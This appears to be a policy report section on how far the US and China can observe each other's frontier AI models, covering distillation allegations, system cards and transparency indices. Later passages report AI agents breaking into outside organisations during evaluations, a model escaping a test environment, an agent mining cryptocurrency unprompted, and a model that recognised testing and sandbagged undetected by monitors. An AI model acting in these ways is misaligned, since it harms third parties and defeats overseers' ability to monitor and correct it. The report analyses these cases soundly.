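OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra rather than the whole model. When it began releasing Astra in September 2026, it said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so most Americans can't test those functions. A Chinese observer using somebody else's account would get the same refusals, and wouldn't have access to the less restricted versions that American companies give CAISI.

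Even people who evade OpenAI's block and Anthropic's ownership rule cannot use some of the most important cyber abilities, because of the limits on Mythos Preview and Astra.

### Chinese closed models on sale to Americans

Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max from data centres in several countries, including one in Virginia. TecAdmin lists the price in Virginia and Singapore as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Tests that produced 100 million output tokens would cost $450 plus the charge for input, which a university department could afford. Anyone who only wants to try the model can use Alibaba's web chat.

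American testers still learn less than they would if they had the weights. Alibaba does not offer fine-tuning for Qwen4-Max in any region. It also runs the servers in both Virginia and Singapore, so it could see an evaluator's questions or withdraw the service.

ByteDance sells its closed models to foreign businesses through BytePlus, its international cloud service, but it is uncertain whether American customers can get its newest flagship, or get it as soon as Chinese customers do. ByteDance's best models are therefore the publicly available Chinese models that Americans can least count on being able to test.

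### The distillation allegations

American companies say that Chinese developers have used their closed models despite the bans. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of training its models on the outputs of American ones. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying "to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs". OpenAI linked the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees and said the employees had hidden where their requests came from. According to The News, neither DeepSeek nor its parent company, High-Flyer, immediately responded to Reuters.

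Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table compares Anthropic's February and September figures.

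| Developer | Exchanges claimed in February 2026 | Exchanges claimed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named without a total |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named without a total |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
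| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |

The September figures cover periods of different lengths, so they don't show how the developers rank in overall use of Claude. If Alibaba's June count was complete, the company must have averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July to reach its September total. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly three million a day, but the June count may have missed earlier traffic that Anthropic only later traced to Alibaba.

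The American government made similar accusations. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned of industrial-scale distillation and singled out China, ASIS International reported. That month Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) lists the six companies named in the advisory: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the activity had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

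### Evidence and replies

No outsider has publicly confirmed the numbers. Anthropic holds the records, so others have to take its counts on trust. It said in February that it had identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and technical infrastructure, and that in some cases unnamed industry partners had seen the same activity. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and in its letter to the senators it asked Congress to penalise those companies and tighten controls on chips.

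The joint advisory adds some support, though it is unclear how much the agencies found out themselves and how much American companies told them. StepFun appears in the advisory but not among the seven developers in Anthropic's September report, so the agencies probably had at least one other source. Chinese developers probably used American closed models extensively without permission. The exact volumes, and how much the outputs improved any particular Chinese model, are much less certain.

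China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also rejected the accusations, but Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that she had not read the documents. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP.

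The commerce ministry was right that distillation is common and that Americans use Chinese models too. Thinking Machines generated some of Inkling's training data with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, while Anthropic complains of accounts with false identities and of broken terms. The ministry's statement did not address those accounts. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, making much the same defence as the ministry. Anthropic later named SenseTime among the developers it accused.

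Fortune (2026) described the February dispute as being about the line between fraud and normal industry practice. The Chinese developers would have learned the same things about American models from the exchanges whether or not the accounts were fraudulent.

### Copying answers and measuring ability

If the allegations are even roughly true, Chinese developers know far more about American models than the formal bans suggest. A thorough test of a thousand tasks, with five attempts at each and a hundred requests per attempt, would take 500,000 exchanges, about a third of one per cent of the total Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

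But a developer that collects outputs for training wants good answers to the kinds of question its own model handles badly, and can discard the rest. To estimate what the American model can do, it would have to fix a set of tasks in advance, count the failures and try different settings. Anthropic describes something close to assessment in one case. It says that Z.ai's researchers first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, both of which they judged less protected. The researchers had evidently compared the models' safeguards, but that comparison would not measure how well each model could attack a computer system.

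Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It can only report attempts that it detected, but organisations need approval to use these models, so large-scale use through false accounts would be difficult. A Chinese developer could therefore know a lot about Opus while having very little first-hand knowledge of Mythos.

The company that runs a closed model also learns about its users. Anthropic said in February that it had noticed MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and had matched its timing to MiniMax's product plans. In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba had used Claude in research on model design and in building its training systems. If so, Anthropic saw parts of Chinese development that it could not have learned about from a downloaded model. It says it shares such findings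 with the authorities where appropriate.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, and DeepSeek did something similar with selected users. If so, an outsider who tested either service at the time could have measured an American model without knowing it. There is no sign that forwarding affected the British and American institutes' tests of the hosted Kimi K3. Testers can rule out forwarding by running a model's weights themselves.

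We can also infer little about how people have used a model from whether they were allowed to use it. Americans have been free to test Qwen4-Max since its launch, yet TecAdmin noted that nobody had independently verified the scores in Alibaba's launch charts. Chinese developers had no permission to use Claude but may have sent it well over a hundred million requests. Neither government has published what it learned from such use of the other country's closed models, and on the Chinese side any useful findings may never have left the companies.

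## What developers publish about models they keep closed

A researcher in Beijing whom OpenAI won't accept as a customer can still read a long public account of what GPT-6 Astra can do. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model. The card covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, the model's usefulness for AI research and its misbehaviour in tests. The best argument that the United States is still the easier country to observe relies on documents like this one, because they describe dangerous abilities that Chinese observers cannot measure. The strength of this argument depends on what Chinese developers publish about their own models and on how far a rival can trust what it reads.

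### What the Astra card tells a rival

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into three fields and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. It judged Astra Critical in cybersecurity (its first model at that level), High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, which means helping to build better AI. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

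OpenAI publishes many of the scores behind these judgements. In biology, Astra passed the company's provisional mark on three of the four tests for High and none of the four for Critical. It scored 56 per cent on a set of virology questions, compared with an average of 22 per cent for 36 human experts. To measure self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 faults from the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 per cent of them. This figure would help a Chinese laboratory judge how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. The laboratory could not measure it independently, even with an account, because the experiments are private.

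The card also shows how much refusals can hide from customers. On 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63 per cent, but 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. For some of the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of Astra that it had trained not to refuse and does not sell.

Several outside organisations tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI summarises their results. Astra scored 57.8 per cent on a virology test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, which was close to OpenAI's own figure. Irregular set 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, of which Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 34. UK AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6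 Sol. UK AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

OpenAI says almost nothing about how it made the model. Its two short paragraphs on training mention diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning, but not the model's size, its architecture, the amount of data or the computing power used. The company also withholds the names of software in which Astra found flaws, its detailed scenarios for biological attacks and its full internal report on safeguards. Publishing those could help attackers. Withholding the model's size and computing power is more likely to protect OpenAI from competitors.

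### Qwen4-Max and the Chinese technical papers

Alibaba disclosed nearly the opposite set of facts about Qwen4-Max. It gave the closed model's total and active parameters and said that it had changed several parts of the architecture. TecAdmin lists Alibaba's scores on tests of programming and AI agent work, in which the model beat Claude Opus 5.5 on some and was far behind on others. TechNode adds that the average cost of a task on Alibaba's own office-work benchmark fell from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan. Neither account mentions a test of how much the model could contribute to a biological or chemical attack. Alibaba had not published a technical report or model card at launch, so readers have few other sources.

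American readers therefore know the size of Qwen4-Max but not how Alibaba thinks it could be misused. Chinese readers know what dangers OpenAI sees in Astra, but OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. American readers can partly make up for the missing assessment of Qwen4-Max by paying for API access and running their own tests.

Chinese developers of open models have published much more about their methods. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on V3 explained the architecture and training in enough detail for engineers elsewhere to copy parts of them. It reported results in mathematics, programming and general knowledge but had no section on weapons or cyberattack. When the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company added safety tests. These mostly measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how easily users could get around its safeguards, not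 how much it could help a skilled attacker.

Moonshot has since come closer to the American practice. It compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version that lacked the safety measures, which gave foreigners a score for a dangerous ability. The comparison covered only one field, while OpenAI reported on three.

Chinese companies may have tested their models without publishing the results. They must submit a security assessment to the authorities before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the internet regulator publishes lists of approved services but not the assessments. The rules concentrate on forbidden content, so the assessments may contain little about biology or hacking. Ding and Anderson also report that in November 2026 an official of China's planning ministry said the country intended to build security measures into AI development. Chinese officials may therefore know more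 about their country's models than the companies publish.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, shows a much smaller difference between the two countries. Of its 100 items, each worth a point, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, and the rest concern the model itself and what happens after release. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their practices. They scored 13 companies, and gathered the information themselves for six of those.

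| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | Not scored | 26 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |

The nine American companies in the 2025 index averaged 43 points, and the two Chinese companies averaged 29. Most of the gap comes from IBM, which scored 95, and Writer, which scored 72. Without them, the American average is 31. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, and neither has a model that a Chinese laboratory would regard as a leading rival.

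The Chinese companies' failure to send in reports does not fully explain their low scores. Anthropic did not prepare a report either, and it had the highest score in the table. OpenAI prepared one and scored three points higher than DeepSeek.

The average score for all companies rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from stricter marking, because the researchers replaced many items and raised the standard for others. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for instance, gave its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.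 The index has no trend for China because it included no Chinese companies before 2025.

A rival that wants to know about dangerous abilities will learn more from what companies disclose about risk assessment. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind substantially ahead of the next group of companies, which had major gaps in this kind of disclosure. That group included the American companies xAI and Meta as well as the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The American advantage in disclosing risk assessments therefore comes from three companies. If one of them stopped publishing system cards, China would lose a large part of what it can read about the most advanced American models.

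### Withheld American models

American developers also publish information about models that most people cannot use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, and its extra safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A Chinese reader can learn that the underlying model is more capable in those fields than the public product, which testing Fable 5.1 might not have revealed.

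On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. At the beginning of September, it described the model's cyber abilities and the remaining risks. Foreign governments therefore had almost four weeks' notice that a model of this kind probably existed.

They know much less about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model and that it had done badly in internal safety tests. The report did not establish how much more capable it was than GPT-6 Astra, or whether OpenAI kept the model and went on using it internally.

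Accidents revealed more about internal American systems in 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out during an internal evaluation, and in August it published a technical report. METR investigated separately and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including an unreleased internal one, had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

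These reports are evidence of ability as well as of poor control. A break-in at a real company shows that a model could defeat defences somebody was relying on, whereas a benchmark score shows only how it did on an artificial task. But incidents are a poor measure of how often a model would succeed, because the public rarely hears about failed attempts. Success also depends on the target, so an attack on a weakly defended company may reveal little about what the same model could do to a military network.

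The Hugging Face case also shows that observers do not depend entirely on what a developer chooses to disclose. The victim published first, and METR then supplied details from outside the company. A rival government could have learned of the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing, though it would probably not have learned who was responsible.

### Looking for the same in China

Chinese researchers have made disclosures of this kind too. Around the end of 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba published a paper on an AI agent called ROME, reporting that it had used their computers to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to. They noticed when the company's security systems raised alarms. They reported this unwanted behaviour voluntarily, much as American developers later did, though they did not report a break-in at another organisation.

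People outside China discovered the best-known Chinese case of 2026, Kimi K3's escape from a test environment, while testing the model. They could test it because Moonshot offers its models abroad. Anyone can now repeat the test with the weights. If a model used only inside Moonshot, ByteDance or Alibaba escaped, the public would find out only if the company, an employee or a victim reported it.

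A secret AI model is less likely to come to light in China than in the United States. Reporters, former employees, Congress and independent evaluators all press American companies to explain themselves. Chinese journalists have less freedom to investigate large companies or the state, and foreign reporters have less access to the companies' staff. A year without news of a secret Chinese model is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than a year without such news in the United States. But the lack of news is not evidence that one does exist. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, and several publish their best-known models within days of launch, which gives them less time to build a large secret lead.

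Even less is public about models made for governments and armies. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security agencies that only people working in classified settings can use. The next month the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Reuters found about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot see how either side has adapted these models or what secret data it has added.

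The contracts and tenders do not show whether either state has built a general-purpose model stronger than its companies' best. Outsiders could more plausibly have missed a secret version of an existing commercial model than the training of a new one from scratch, which would be much harder to hide.

### How far a rival can believe a system card

A Chinese official might reasonably distrust the Astra card. OpenAI decided which tests to run, which results to publish and where to set the thresholds. It competes for customers and investors, who may find a dangerous model impressive, but it also wants regulators to think the danger is under control. It therefore has reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, and a reader can't assume that it does either.

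The judgement that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity shows the difficulty, because the most important evidence for it comes from experiments that OpenAI ran itself, on products it does not name. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into the official version of a widely used browser after 41 hours in total, working without expert guidance, and gained higher privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully protected target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Different targets and time limits could explain the contrast.

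Developers can also change their thresholds. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic had made its threshold for new biological and chemical threats harder to reach and had called the change a clarification. If he is right, two successive cards that both place a model below the threshold may be based on different standards. The underlying scores are safer to compare, if the company ran the same test in the same way.

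Developers' summaries of outside tests can also be incomplete. According to the card, Astra attacked systems outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) of a simulated exercise designed by UK AISI. The institute's own report, published on 28 September, gave a rate of 29.2 per cent for one type of attack. The two figures probably come from different set-ups, but someone who read only the card would have got a milder impression. The outside testers also had little time. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days. It found that Astra often recognised it was being tested, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

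OpenAI may not know about some of the errors. When its researchers told Astra to secretly do badly on tests, their monitors often failed to notice, and the company admits that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. Astra's perfect score on one public hacking benchmark may be too high, because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. On 22 September, almost three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected several medical scores because it had set up the tests wrongly, which readers could not have known from the original card.

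There are nevertheless good reasons to believe much of what these cards contain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among its main points that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which a company would not invent to attract customers. OpenAI also declared the model Critical, which obliged it to add costly safeguards and limit access. Since January 2026, Californian law has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Chinese officials cannot enforce that law, but it gives developers another reason not to lie outright.

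An American laboratory can avoid such judgements about an open Chinese model by running the weights. But for a withheld model, or for abilities a developer removed before release, the developer's own figures may be the only evidence. American companies have published more of these figures than Chinese companies have.

Some of OpenAI's claims will also become easier to check. The company reported the flaws that Astra found to the makers of the affected software, who usually publish a notice after fixing a serious flaw. A Chinese security team could then study the flaws and judge how hard they were to find. It would first have to work out which flaws Astra had found, and it would still not know how many of Astra's attempts had failed.
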